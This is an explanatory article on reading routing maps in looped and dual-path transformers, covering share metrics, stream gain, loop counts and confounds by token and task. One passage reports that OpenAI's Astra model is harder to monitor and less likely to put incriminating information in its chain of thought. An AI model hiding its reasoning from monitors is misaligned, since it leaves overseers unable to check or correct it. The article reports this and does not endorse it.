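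There is a reasonable case for the word "choose". The assignment of depth to tokens comes from training rather than a hand-written list, usually differs from one input to another, and in many of these designs determines what the model computes. People say that a chess program chooses a move without meaning that it is conscious, and a router could be said to choose in the same sense. This also lends some support to Frey and colleagues' description of gate values as showing how the trained model "chose to allocate" between paths, since training could have arrived at other values.

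A chess program compares possible moves before it plays one, but none of these routers works out what would happen with and without another loop before deciding. Ouro's second training stage uses such a comparison to teach the gate, but the trained gate only estimates the answer from the current vector. In the dual-path model, favoring the wide path involves no tradeoff, because the deep path runs in full regardless. The word also suggests that the extra depth went where it would help, which is the need claim, but a router can assign depth without that being true.

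I would use Ouro's gate as the threshold for saying that a model "chooses its own depth", within the limits that people set. The gate is learned, and it uses intermediate results to determine whether more computation happens.

In Huginn, a hand-written rule makes the decision using evidence from the model. T-LoopFormer assigns depth by token and position. The dual-path model learns how to weight deep and wide results but doesn't choose how deep to go. Its map can still be informative, since changing the weighting may affect the output as much as skipping a loop would.

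### Looping in deployed models

The open model Nanbeige 4.2 runs its 22 layers twice for every token, so a map of its loop counts would show the same value everywhere. According to Raschka, its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, and that more passes barely helped and made training much slower. Researchers can also download Ouro and Huginn and record where their exit rules stop the loop. But Bae and colleagues note that most looped models use the same number of loops for every token, partly because early exits leave gaps in the stored keys and values.

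Much less is public about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The claim that it loops comes from the press. That week, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, identified the technique as looping and presented its use as fact, crediting The Information. The nearest thing to a confirmation is Kahn's paraphrase of OpenAI researchers, who said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

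Kahn's quotes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, do not confirm it. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's does not confirm it either, because that could be true of a looped model or an ordinary one. The estimate of three to four loops in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is its author's guess from that statement. The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that the statement would be consistent with a loop count that OpenAI keeps low for now but could easily raise.

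OpenAI's launch documents don't settle the matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview doesn't mention looping or any other aspect of the architecture, and Pachocki has said that some causes of the decline in monitorability don't depend on architecture. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not layers, loops or routers. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them.

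Even if Astra loops, it may give every token the same number of passes, as Nanbeige does. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the press reports describe a router that varies depth by token, and no commercial model is known to give its users a routing map.

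## Choose the number to plot

Several different numbers can fill the cells of a dual-path routing map, and the same token can look deep on one map and wide on another. To define them, subtract the incoming vector x from each path's result. This leaves the path's own update:

Δ_d = h_deep − x

Δ_w = h_wide − x

The gates scale these updates, so the layer's combined update is

u = g_d Δ_d + g_w Δ_w

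In the table, ‖Δ_d‖ is the length of the vector Δ_d (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), a raised dot is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and qₖ is the stop weight on loop k.

| Number | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gates | g_d and g_w | The factor on each path's result |
| Deep share | g_d‖Δ_d‖ / (g_d‖Δ_d‖ + g_w‖Δ_w‖) | The deep path's part of the update, by length |
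| Projection share | (g_d Δ_d · u) / ‖u‖² | The deep path's part of the update, by length and direction |
| Expected loop count | 1q₁ + 2q₂ + … + Kq_K | The average loop number behind the deep path's result |

A token might have gates of 0.6 for the deep path and 0.3 for the wide path, with updates of length 2 and 8. The deep gate is twice the wide gate, but the deep path adds a vector of length 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the wide path adds one of length 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the deep share is 1.2 / 3.6 = 0.33. If the two updates are at right angles, the deep path's projection share is 1.2² / (1.2² + 2.4²) = 0.20.

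### From weights to lengths

Attention researchers made the same correction a few years earlier. An attention weight scales the vector that one position copies from another, and many researchers treated the weight alone as a measure of contribution. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scales. They tried this on BERT, an early transformer, using 992 Wikipedia passages.

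BERT puts very large attention weights on commas, periods and the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors it multiplies by those weights are short, so these tokens contribute little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. A map of the weights alone would miss this. It would also miss that BERT plays down common words, because BERT does so by giving them shorter vectors, and the weights have almost no relation to how common a word is.

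Frey and colleagues make the same adjustment when they report the deep share alongside the raw gates.

In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks called experts. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) ranks these experts by the same product, gate times output length, because an expert with a large gate may still produce a short vector. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this ranking with one based on the exact change in a layer's output when each expert is removed. In four models, the two rankings mostly agreed on about 95% of the experts to remove, and on roughly 85% in the worst case. That supports gate times length as a measure of what a component adds to its layer, at least when averaged over half a million tokens.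 The error could be larger in one cell of a routing map, which describes a single token.

Liu and colleagues also found that choosing which experts to keep by the average length of their output alone, without the gate, preserved performance better across 16 varied benchmarks. So how much a component adds on a sample of text is an imperfect guide to how useful it is in general.

### Direction and cancellation

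Lengths alone can't show whether two updates reinforce or oppose each other. For that, Frey and colleagues record the cosine between them:

cosine = (Δ_d · Δ_w) / (‖Δ_d‖ ‖Δ_w‖)

The cosine similarity between updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gates don't affect it, because scaling a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction.

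The next table keeps the gates and update lengths of the worked example and varies only the cosine.

| Cosine | Length of combined update | Deep share | Projection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 2.68 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 2.08 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 1.20 | 0.33 | −1.00 |

The deep share stays at 0.33 throughout, although the combined update shrinks to a third of its original length, because the share's denominator adds the lengths of the two updates regardless of their directions. If the scaled updates had equal lengths and opposite directions, they would cancel completely, but the deep share would be 0.5. A reader would see a balanced cell even though the two paths together had no net effect.

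The projection share corrects for this by counting only the part of the deep path's update that lies along the combined update. At a cosine of −0.5 that part is zero. At −1 the deep path's update points opposite to the combined update, so its share is −1 and the wide path's is 2. The two shares still add up to 1, but negative shares and shares above 1 are hard to show on a color scale that runs from 0 to 1. When the updates cancel completely, the projection share is undefined.

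The projection share and the deep share always show the same path contributing more than half. When the cosine between the two paths' updates is 0, they also put tokens in the same order, so one map is a higher-contrast version of the other. Frey and colleagues found mostly low cosines in the middle layers, so the choice between the two shares should matter little there. They conclude that the paths process the same input differently. The low cosines rule out near-copies, but two unrelated vectors with 768 entries would also have a cosine close to 0, so low cosines don't show that both updates are useful.

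There is limited evidence that direction matters in practice. In *TENP*, He, Zhu and Xiong (2026) removed 40% of the neurons inside a model's experts, choosing them either by the length of each neuron's output or by its projection onto the expert's whole output. Choosing by projection scored slightly better, averaging 51.0 against 48.7 on four benchmarks, but nearly all of the difference came from one coding test.

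*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) raises another objection to lengths. A few entries of a transformer's vectors are often far larger than the rest, and squaring the entries to compute a length makes these outliers count even more. A deep share could then mostly reflect what each path did to a few entries. The projection share and the cosine have the same problem because they also multiply entries together. Ferrando and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between each component's entries and the total's, and count a component as contributing more the closer it is to the total.

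The deep share is a reasonable default where the cosine is close to 0 or positive. Where the cosine is clearly negative, the projection share better describes what the layer did, and the length of the combined update should appear next to it.

### The part that both shares leave out

Both shares describe only the new updates, but the gates also scale the old vector x. Substituting x + Δ_d and x + Δ_w into the layer's equation gives

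y = g_d (x + Δ_d) + g_w (x + Δ_w)

y = (g_d + g_w) x + g_d Δ_d + g_w Δ_w

The factor on x is the stream gain. It is always 1 in an ordinary transformer. It also starts at 1 in the dual-path model, where both gates start at 0.5, but training can change it. In the worked example it is 0.9, so if x has a length of 20, the layer carries forward a vector of length 18 and adds an update of length 2.7. The deep share of 0.33 is a share of that update only.

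The gates therefore do two jobs, which are easier to see with the stream gain, G, taken outside the brackets:

y = G (x + (g_d/G) Δ_d + (g_w/G) Δ_w)

The ratio of the gates sets the mix of the two updates, and their sum scales the whole output vector. Gates of 0.1 and 0.1 give an output in the same direction as gates of 0.5 and 0.5, but one fifth as long. In the model that Frey and colleagues plotted, most tokens have small and roughly equal gates in the first five layers. Those layers apply about half of each update and then shrink the whole vector, so the small raw gates don't mean that the layers barely use either path.

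A high deep gate can also mainly preserve a token's existing vector, with little contribution from looping. Suppose the deep path's update to a token has length 0.5 and the wide path's has length 8. A deep gate of 0.9 and a wide gate of 0.1 give a stream gain of 1, so the layer keeps the old vector at full size and adds only a tenth of the wide update.

A layer with a low stream gain shrinks the whole vector, which makes earlier updates smaller relative to later ones. This happens because each sublayer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, so its own update doesn't shrink along with the stream. An update made in layer 6 of a 16-layer model is multiplied by the stream gains of the ten layers after it. If each gain is 0.8, about 11% of the update's length remains at the end; if each is 1.1, the update grows to 2.6 times its original length. Two cells in different rows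 can therefore have the same deep share even though their updates contribute very different amounts to the final vector.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows how much such an omission can matter. It uses a ratio with the same form as the deep share to measure how much of an attention block's output comes from other tokens rather than the token itself. In BERT, that share is 97% when computed from attention weights alone, 85% when vector lengths are included, and 22% when the vector that the block carries forward unchanged is also counted.

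Training results show that the stream gain matters in the dual-path model too. In the revised version of their paper, Frey and colleagues cap the sum of the gates at 1 while keeping the ratio between them. At the 160M budget, with an even split and four loops, the cap improved bits per byte from 1.017 to 1.010 on web text and from 0.920 to 0.905 on Wikipedia. Without the cap, a 32-layer model failed to train. For any given pair of updates, the cap doesn't change the deep share or the projection share, so neither number could have revealed the problem.

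The May version tested only 16 layers, so the 32-layer run also helps show whether the dual-path model's advantages hold at greater depth. With the cap, the 32-layer dual-path model had about a third fewer parameters than the wide-only model. It scored slightly worse on web text (1.014 against 1.008) but better on GSM8K (17.5% against 12.6%). In deeper models, the dual-path design seems to keep its advantage in math but lose its advantage in predicting ordinary text.

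*Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a ratio hiding a change in scale. With half of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model switched off, perplexity was 17 when the surviving experts kept their original weights and 258,622 when those weights were scaled up to add to 1, which left their proportions unchanged. The weights in that design don't apply to the carried stream, so scaling them up makes the experts' output overwhelm it. In the dual-path block, a common factor scales the stream and the updates together, so the damage would take a different form. In both designs, a plot of shares within a layer would not show the change in scale.

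A map of the deep share should therefore come with a second map of the stream gain, which requires only adding the two gates.

### Deep share is not depth

The "deep" in deep share refers to a path. It doesn't indicate how many loops contributed to that path's result, which the expected loop count measures.

Suppose the deep path has four loops, and the probabilities of stopping after the first three are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The stop weights are then 0.5, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.36, with the fourth loop taking whatever is left. The expected loop count is

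1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.26

The gates do not appear in this calculation, so the count is 2.26 whether the deep share is 0.05 or 0.95. The stop weights do affect the deep share, because they affect the length of the deep path's update, but you cannot work out the count from the share.

The same number is also the number of loop steps that reach the output, counting each by its weight in the average. Each loop builds on the one before, so the result of the fourth loop includes the changes made by the first three. The first loop's change therefore enters the average with a weight of 1, the second's with 0.5, the third's with 0.4 and the fourth's with 0.36, which add up to 2.26.

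Depth and deep share can rank two tokens in opposite orders. One token has a deep share of 0.8 and an expected loop count of 1.2, and another has a deep share of 0.2 and a count of 3.6. If the wide path counts as a single pass, the average number of passes behind the first token's update is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.16, and for the second it is 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.52. The first token looks far deeper on the usual map, but its update had less repeated processing behind it. This average is only a rough guide because it has the weaknesses of both deep share and expected loop count.

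The expected loop count has weaknesses of its own. It is an average, so in the example, where 86% of the weight is on the first and fourth loops, 2.26 describes neither well. It also counts every loop equally, even if the last two barely changed the vector. Plotting the length of each loop's change would show which loops had little effect.

### What a direct read-out supports

Frey and colleagues call their gate a direct read-out and argue that it has an advantage over other routers, because the dual-path block computes both updates for every token at every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, or one that skips layers, the rejected option never runs, so nobody can observe what it would have added.

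This is a good argument for the contribution claim, that the map measures what each path added. A researcher can record the gates and both updates during an ordinary run and calculate the shares exactly. But the argument supports plotting the deep share or the projection share better than it supports plotting the gate, which is only one factor in a contribution.

The argument doesn't extend to the effect claim, that the allocation changes the output. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *DecompX* that reducing a vector to a single number loses information, including whether it counts for or against a particular prediction. A deep share of 0.8 could come from an update that raises the probability of the right token, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Their method for attention keeps the separate vectors and follows them through the remaining layers to the output. A similar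 method might work for the two paths, though it would need approximations wherever a later layer is nonlinear.

Even a more complete measure of contributions can mislead. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested several measures on sentences in which one word determines the form of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the deciding word, and multiplying them by vector length helped a lot. But the fuller 2021 measure, which includes the carried stream, made it look as if BERT could not use the word at all. Zeroing the word's contribution and measuring how much the layer's output changed showed that BERT did use it.

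None of the four numbers includes the loss, so they can't support the claim that a token needed the extra compute either. A high expected loop count shows that later loops had a large weight in the deep path's result, but the prediction might have been just as good after one loop.

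## Read the map by layer, token and task

Before explaining a map's brightest cells, it helps to check whether the values in each row differ from token to token. If they barely differ, the row shows a property of the layer, not of individual tokens.

### Does the map vary at all?

Fontanari, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *LRCC*, measure this with the effective fraction of paths. LRCC, short for low-rank conditional computation, adds routers to a finished model. It splits each weight matrix into components, ordered by how much they matter to the layer's output, and defines a few paths through each block that keep more or fewer of them. A router then picks one path for each token. A token on a cheap path uses fewer parameters but goes through just as many layers. For each router,

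effective fraction = exp(H) / T

H = −(f₁ ln f₁ + f₂ ln f₂ + … + f_T ln f_T)

where T is the number of paths and f₁ to f_T are the shares of tokens that take each one. H is the entropy of the choices, a measure of how evenly they spread. The fraction is 1 if the router uses all paths equally often and 1/T if it sends every token down the same one.

Suppose a router has four paths and uses them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94, and exp(0.94) is 2.56, so the choices are as varied as an even split among 2.56 paths. The effective fraction is 2.56 / 4 = 0.64.

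On Wikipedia text, Fontanari and colleagues found that some blocks of Llama-2-7B used almost all their paths, while others ran in their original form for every token. The path varied in more blocks as the compute budget shrank. A map of this model would have informative rows next to rows that are the same for every token.

The effective fraction measures how evenly a router uses its paths, but not what its choices depend on, so a router that picked paths at random would score 1. It also ignores how different the paths are, so switching between two near-copies counts as much as switching between the paths that use the least and most compute. The lowest possible score depends on the number of paths. With two paths, a score of 0.5 means the router always picks the same one, but with ten, it means the choices are as varied as an even split among five.

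Dual-path gates vary continuously, so there are no separate paths to count. A reader can sort each layer's deep shares into bins and apply the same formula, or report their standard deviation. Frey and colleagues plot the two gates against each other. In the early layers, the gates are small and similar. In the last six layers, tokens form two clusters, one with a deep gate near 1 and one with a wide gate near 1, so most of the variation between tokens is in the late rows.

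### Layers and word classes

The deep share also differs between layers. Counting the first layer as layer 0, it averages 0.28 to 0.40 in layers 2 to 9 and rises to 0.5 to 0.6 in the last two. Frey and colleagues found the same pattern in models with two, three and four loops, each with an even split of the compute budget.

This finding is about layers, since a model that applied one fixed pair of gates to every token in a layer could produce the same averages. To compare tokens, a reader should first subtract each row's average. A deep share of 0.45 has the same color in every row of the map, but it is unusually high in layer 5 and unusually low in layer 15.

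To compare word classes, Frey and colleagues ran an automatic part-of-speech tagger on Wikipedia articles, GSM8K's math problems and TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, with an added rule for digits and arithmetic symbols. They gave each token the tag of the stretch of text it overlapped most. They then averaged the deep share for every class with at least ten tokens.

| Deep share | Classes | Examples |
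|---|---|---|
| Highest | Spaces, punctuation, symbols | "," "=" "-" |
| Middle | Numbers, nouns | "2", "Question", "Answer" |
| Lowest | Adverbs, particles, pronouns, adjectives, verbs | "also", "to", "it", "many", "made" |

The order was about the same in all three sets. Frey and colleagues summarize it by saying that symbolic and structural tokens go to compute and words go to capacity.

Some of the labels can mislead. In the abstract, "arithmetic tokens" are on the deep side, but that group combines symbols, which are among the deepest tokens, with numbers, which are in the middle. In "6 × 7 =", the deep tokens are therefore more likely to be "×" and "=" than "6" and "7". "Function words" are on the wide side, but in a later experiment that label covers verbs and adjectives, which linguists count as content words. "The" and "of", the most typical function words, are at neither extreme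 of the published order.

The "spaces" class is also narrower than it sounds. The models use GPT-2's tokenizer, which attaches an ordinary space to the word after it, so a token made only of white space is usually a line break or part of a longer gap. The examples given for nouns, "Question" and "Answer", are part of the question sets' template. If such words make up many of the nouns, the average for nouns is a poor guide to nouns in ordinary prose.

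Averages can also hide most of the variation. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) measured how much GPT-2 Medium depends on the nonlinear part of its feed-forward networks for different kinds of token. In every layer, the model depended on it more for content words than for punctuation, but the differences within each class were much larger than those between classes. If the deep share behaves similarly, knowing that a token is a verb does little to help predict the value in its cell on the map.

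### The token or its context?

A map could follow word classes closely because the model has learned how tokens such as commas usually need to be processed, or only because each token in the vocabulary gets about the same gate value wherever it appears. In the second case, the map would show little more than which token is at each position.

Mixture-of-experts models provide some evidence on this, though their routers choose which parameters to use, not how many steps to run. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used for the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. An earlier study of the OpenMoE model found that routing hardly depended on context. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes that finding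 to insufficient training of OpenMoE, but this is an untested guess.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Of the experts used in either context, only 14.3% were used in both at the first two routing steps, and 33.3% at the third. The paper concludes that routing is "genuinely semantic". But 14.3% is one in seven, which is what two sets of four experts give if they share one, so the result rests on a few routing choices for a single word. It also lacks a comparison with two phrases in which "bank" means the same thing. If "the central bank" and "a commercial bank" differed just as much, the cause would be the surrounding words in general, not the meaning of "bank".

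*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* tried to separate the influence of the token from that of its context. It trained a gate to predict where the nonlinear step matters, and gave it either the full vector, only the part that came from the token itself, or only the part that context had added. The score is the chance that the gate ranks a token where the step matters above one where it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In layer 23, the full vector scored 0.609, context alone 0.605 and the token alone 0.567. The paper concludes that token identity adds nothing. It adds almost nothing once the gate has the context, but the token alone still gets about three fifths of the full vector's margin over chance. All three scores are also low, so there is little signal to divide between token and context.

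The first row of a dual-path map depends only on the token. To measure how quickly the influence of context grows in later rows, a researcher could average the deep share for each vocabulary entry in each layer, then calculate how much of the variation in new text these averages predict. The text has to be new because a token that occurs only once matches its own average perfectly. If the averages predicted 90% of the variation in some layer, a lookup table could replace most of that row, and anyone explaining a bright cell by what the model was working out would need strong evidence.

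### One answer, two opposite readings

One token in the dual-path paper shows how easy it is to find an explanation for a single cell. One plotted example is a TriviaQA question with the answer "Oxygen", which the tokenizer splits into "Oxy" and "gen". In the May 2026 version, Frey and colleagues call "Oxy" "the most deep-leaning position in the sequence" and place the words of the question on the wide side. In the revised version, they call the same token the most wide-leaning one and explain this as factual recall, which draws on the wide path's larger store of parameters.

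The two descriptions can't both be right about the same gate values, but they could be if the values came from different trained models. More importantly, either result is easy to explain. A deep answer token would suggest that answering took extra thought, and a wide one that the model looked the answer up. If we could explain the cell whichever way it turned out, it isn't evidence for the explanation we choose. A proper test would be to predict beforehand that recall should be wide, and then check many answers.

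The test would also have to use the right column. At "Oxy", the model already has "Oxy" as input and is predicting "gen", which takes little recall with the question and half of the answer in context. It had to predict "Oxy" one position earlier, at the token directly before the answer, such as the colon after "Answer". Some of the recall may have happened even earlier, while the model was processing the question, since later positions can use information computed at earlier ones. The color of the "Oxy" column is therefore weak evidence about how the model retrieved the fact.

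*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) builds this offset into its method. To study how mixture-of-experts models produce a given token, it records the experts in use while the model is predicting that token, before the token enters as input. In one experiment, a version of Qwen solved ten math problems, and the paper examined the routes used to predict the marker that ends the model's turn. The routes still clustered by problem, with less than 5% leakage between problems. Since the predicted token was always the same, the differences must have come from the text before it.

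### Line up inputs, predictions and surprisal

Sorting by the input token can give the opposite impression from sorting by the token the model has to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted by the predicted token, using a tool that extracts a provisional prediction from every layer. Determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation marks became the model's top choice in earlier layers than adjectives, verbs and nouns did.

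Punctuation is thus easy to predict, yet it has one of the highest deep shares in the dual-path model. These findings need not conflict, because Frey and colleagues sort by the input token. A comma may be easy to predict, but almost anything can follow it, whereas the token after "made" is often "a", "the" or "by". The deep share might therefore rise with the difficulty of predicting the next token, which is often high after punctuation. It might equally depend on punctuation as such, and averages by input token can't distinguish the two explanations.

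A more useful table has one row for every token in every layer, and records at least:

- the input token and its word class;
- the token to predict and its word class;
- the surprisal, which is the loss on that token;
- the position in the text;
- how common both tokens are.

A researcher can then vary one of these while holding some of the others fixed. For instance, they could take all the commas between positions 100 and 200, split them by the surprisal of the next token, and compare the groups' deep shares in layer 14. If the commas before surprising tokens have a higher deep share, the gate is responding to something besides the comma. Otherwise, it probably gives punctuation a default value.

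Surprisal depends on the token that came next, which was not available to the gate. The model's uncertainty, meaning the entropy of its predicted distribution, doesn't depend on that token, so it is worth recording as well. When the model confidently predicts the wrong token, entropy is low but surprisal is high.

Comparisons need to hold token position fixed because later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict. In the plotted GSM8K solution, for example, the preference for the deep path grows stronger through the arithmetic. The calculation could cause this, or position alone could, and one text isn't enough to tell which.

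The effect of a token's frequency can be mistaken for an effect of its word class, since punctuation marks are common and names are rare. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorted tokens by their number in the vocabulary, a rough guide to frequency, and measured how far the loss fell over six passes through a looped model. It fell by 1.92 nats for punctuation and single bytes and by 3.39 nats for rare tokens. As a share of the starting loss, though, it fell more for punctuation (67%) than for rare tokens (42%). Whether a looped model does more for rare tokens therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in nats or as a percentage, and a comparison between commas and surnames mixes the effect of frequency with any effect of word class.

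Tokens from the same text are not independent. Ten thousand tokens from 20 math problems provide much less evidence than the same number from 2,000 problems, so error bars should come from resampling whole texts.

### Compare tasks on the same tokens

To compare tasks, Frey and colleagues aligned a thousand texts each from GSM8K and TriviaQA at the word "Answer", then subtracted TriviaQA's average deep share from GSM8K's at each layer and relative position. After "Answer", GSM8K's deep share was markedly higher in the late layers. They conclude that the model routes a reasoning task more deeply than a knowledge task.

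Lining up the texts at a shared word is a sensible step, because the questions differ in length. But it doesn't make the tokens comparable. GSM8K solutions are full of symbols, which are deep in all three sets of text, while TriviaQA answers consist mostly of names. Suppose that symbols have a deep share of 0.60 and everything else 0.35, whatever the task. If 40% of the tokens in one task and 10% in the other are symbols, the averages are

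0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.45

0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.375

The first task looks deeper, although the gate treats every kind of token the same in both.

Absolute position may also contribute. GSM8K questions usually run to several sentences, while TriviaQA questions are usually one sentence long, so the first token after "Answer" comes later in a GSM8K text. TriviaQA answers are also short, so we are soon comparing tokens in the middle of a GSM8K calculation with tokens that follow a finished TriviaQA answer.

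A fairer comparison would use tokens that occur in both tasks at similar positions. If "the" or a comma is routed deeper in GSM8K solutions than in TriviaQA texts, the task has some effect beyond its vocabulary. The published results support the claim that text from math solutions has a higher deep share, but they don't establish whether reasoning is the cause.

### A control inside GSM8K

GSM8K's notation could help. Its solutions put each calculation between double angle brackets and then repeat the result outside them, as in "<<6\*7=42>>42 eggs". The model has to predict "42" twice within a few tokens, but it needs to calculate only the first time.

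| Input token | Token to predict | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| = | 42 | Working out 6 × 7 |
| 42 | >> | Closing the brackets |
| >> | 42 | Copying the result |
| 42 | eggs | Finding out what there are 42 of |

The rows for "=" and ">>" both have a symbol as input, with the same token to predict, the same surrounding text and almost the same position. If the deep share is as high at ">>" as at "=", the map probably reflects symbols rather than calculation. The two rows for "42" allow the reverse comparison, since they have the same input and differ only in the token to predict.

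A higher deep share at "=" would be encouraging but ambiguous. Inside the brackets, "=" always comes before a calculated result and ">>" always comes before a copied one, so the model could have learned to route each symbol differently regardless of the work involved. Comparing easy and hard calculations avoids this problem, since "2+2=" and "38\*47=" end in the same token. Repeating a calculation within one text also avoids it. At the second "=", the model can copy "42" from the first result, so the input token and the prediction stay the same but the model no longer needs to calculate. Because the second "=" also comes later in the text, this test needs a comparison text of the same length with a different earlier calculation.

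Copying relies on attention, and the deep path runs attention again in every loop, so a high deep share at ">>" could mean that the deep path is good at finding the number to copy. That would be a legitimate use of the path, though it isn't what most people mean when they say a model is thinking.

### Why other routers show different patterns

The dual-path model gives punctuation and spaces its highest deep shares, but other models with routers often give them less compute. Mohammed's TSA routers gave them less in the Shakespeare passage, and Fontanari and colleagues found that tokens without letters or digits more often took LRCC's lower-compute paths.

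Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, used an exit rule like Huginn's, which stops once the prediction has settled, instead of a learned router. On educational web text, spaces stopped after 3.58 loops on average, numerals after 3.81, punctuation after 4.16 and words after 4.25. In a smaller model trained on simple children's stories, spaces also stopped first, but numerals used the most loops. Logan attributes the change to the data, because the stories contain simple sums that benefit from more loops, while numbers in web text are often isolated and impossible to work out. The order held when Logan evaluated four times as much text, which rules out a small sample as the cause. But the two models also differ in size and in the number of loops used in training, so the data may not be the whole explanation.

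If Logan is right about the numerals, a token may stop early because it was easy or because it was so hard that more loops would not have helped, and a map of loop counts shows both cases in the same color.

In the one text that Bae and colleagues show for Mixture-of-Recursions, "People", "Drugs" and the phrase ending in "-ensively confident" get three loops, "and", a dash and a line break get two, and most other words get one. They take this to mean that depth follows semantic importance, but then "and" and the line break should get the fewest loops, not more than most words. "People" is also the first token, with no context before it, so its position may explain its three loops. And because the designer fixes what share of tokens gets each number of loops, some tokens must get three whether they need them or not.

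| Model | What varies by token | Tokens that get least | Tokens that get most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-path | Deep path's share of the update | Verbs, adjectives, pronouns | Spaces, punctuation, symbols |
| TSA | Size of later layers' updates | Spaces, punctuation | Letters in the middle of words |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | Number of loops | Words of moderate importance | Content-rich words |
| Logan, web text | Loops until the prediction settles | Spaces | Words |
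| LRCC | Parameters used | Tokens without letters or digits | Words and numbers |

Part of the disagreement arises because the methods vary different things, as the second column shows. LRCC varies how many parameters a token uses, which is closer to varying capacity than depth. It uses fewer parameters on punctuation. This fits the dual-path pattern quite well, since punctuation there depends less on the wide path, which has most of the parameters.

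The TSA result is harder to fit in, and shows how the one-position offset can mislead. Mohammed describes spaces and punctuation as predictable, and concludes that the router responds to difficulty. But TSA reads one character at a time, so at a space it must predict the first letter of the next word, which is usually harder than predicting a letter in the middle of one. The router therefore gives less processing to some of the hardest predictions. This may be reasonable, for instance if the first layers have already done all they can, but the plot doesn't support the claim that harder predictions get more processing.

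The remaining difference may come from how the deep share is calculated. TSA, Mixture-of-Recursions and Logan's rule can all give a token less total processing, but the deep share doesn't measure the total because it is a ratio between two paths. Suppose that at a comma the deep path adds an update of length 1.2 and the wide path one of length 0.8, while at the verb "made" the lengths are 2.0 and 4.0. The comma has a deep share of 0.60 and the verb 0.33, yet the verb gets more from both paths. If the real updates followed this pattern, punctuation would look deep mainly because the wide path adds little to it, and the dual-path results would be consistent with the others in suggesting that punctuation needs less processing. Frey and colleagues plot the two lengths by layer but not by word class. Breaking them down by word class would show whether a comma gets more from the deep path than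 a verb does, or just less from the wide one.

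## Change the gates and measure the loss

Overriding the gates tests the effect claim, which is that the allocation changes the output. The text and the weights stay the same, so any change in the loss comes from the new gate values.

If large adjustments to the gates barely change the loss, the allocation hardly affects the predictions, and a map of it can't explain them. A rise in the loss is harder to interpret. The token may have lost the path that was helping it, the new gate values may give later layers inputs unlike those in training, or the forced path may be poorly trained for that token. During training, a gate scales both a path's output and the gradient that reaches the path, so a path with a gate near zero learns almost nothing from that token.

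### Override every gate at once

Frey and colleagues overrode all the gates of one trained model, which has the 80M budget, an even split and four loops. With its learned gates, the model's loss is 2.15 nats per token on GSM8K, 4.13 on TriviaQA and 3.03 on WikiText-103. The table shows how much each override adds to these losses.

| Override | Deep gate, wide gate | Stream gain | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
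|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep path only | 1, 0 | 1 | +5.54 | +4.16 | +5.06 |
| Wide path only | 0, 1 | 1 | +5.43 | +3.62 | +5.63 |
| Even split | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | +2.60 | +2.58 | +2.72 |
| Both fully open | 1, 1 | 2 | +6.39 | +4.97 | +6.19 |
| Shuffled among tokens | Learned values, moved | Varies | +0.51 | +0.94 | +0.69 |

Using only one path raises the loss by 3.6 to 5.6 nats. On GSM8K, using only the deep path lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 2,200. Frey and colleagues conclude that both paths are needed. That is true of this trained model but not necessarily of predicting text in general, since their wide-only model, trained from scratch, predicts web text almost as well as the dual-path one.

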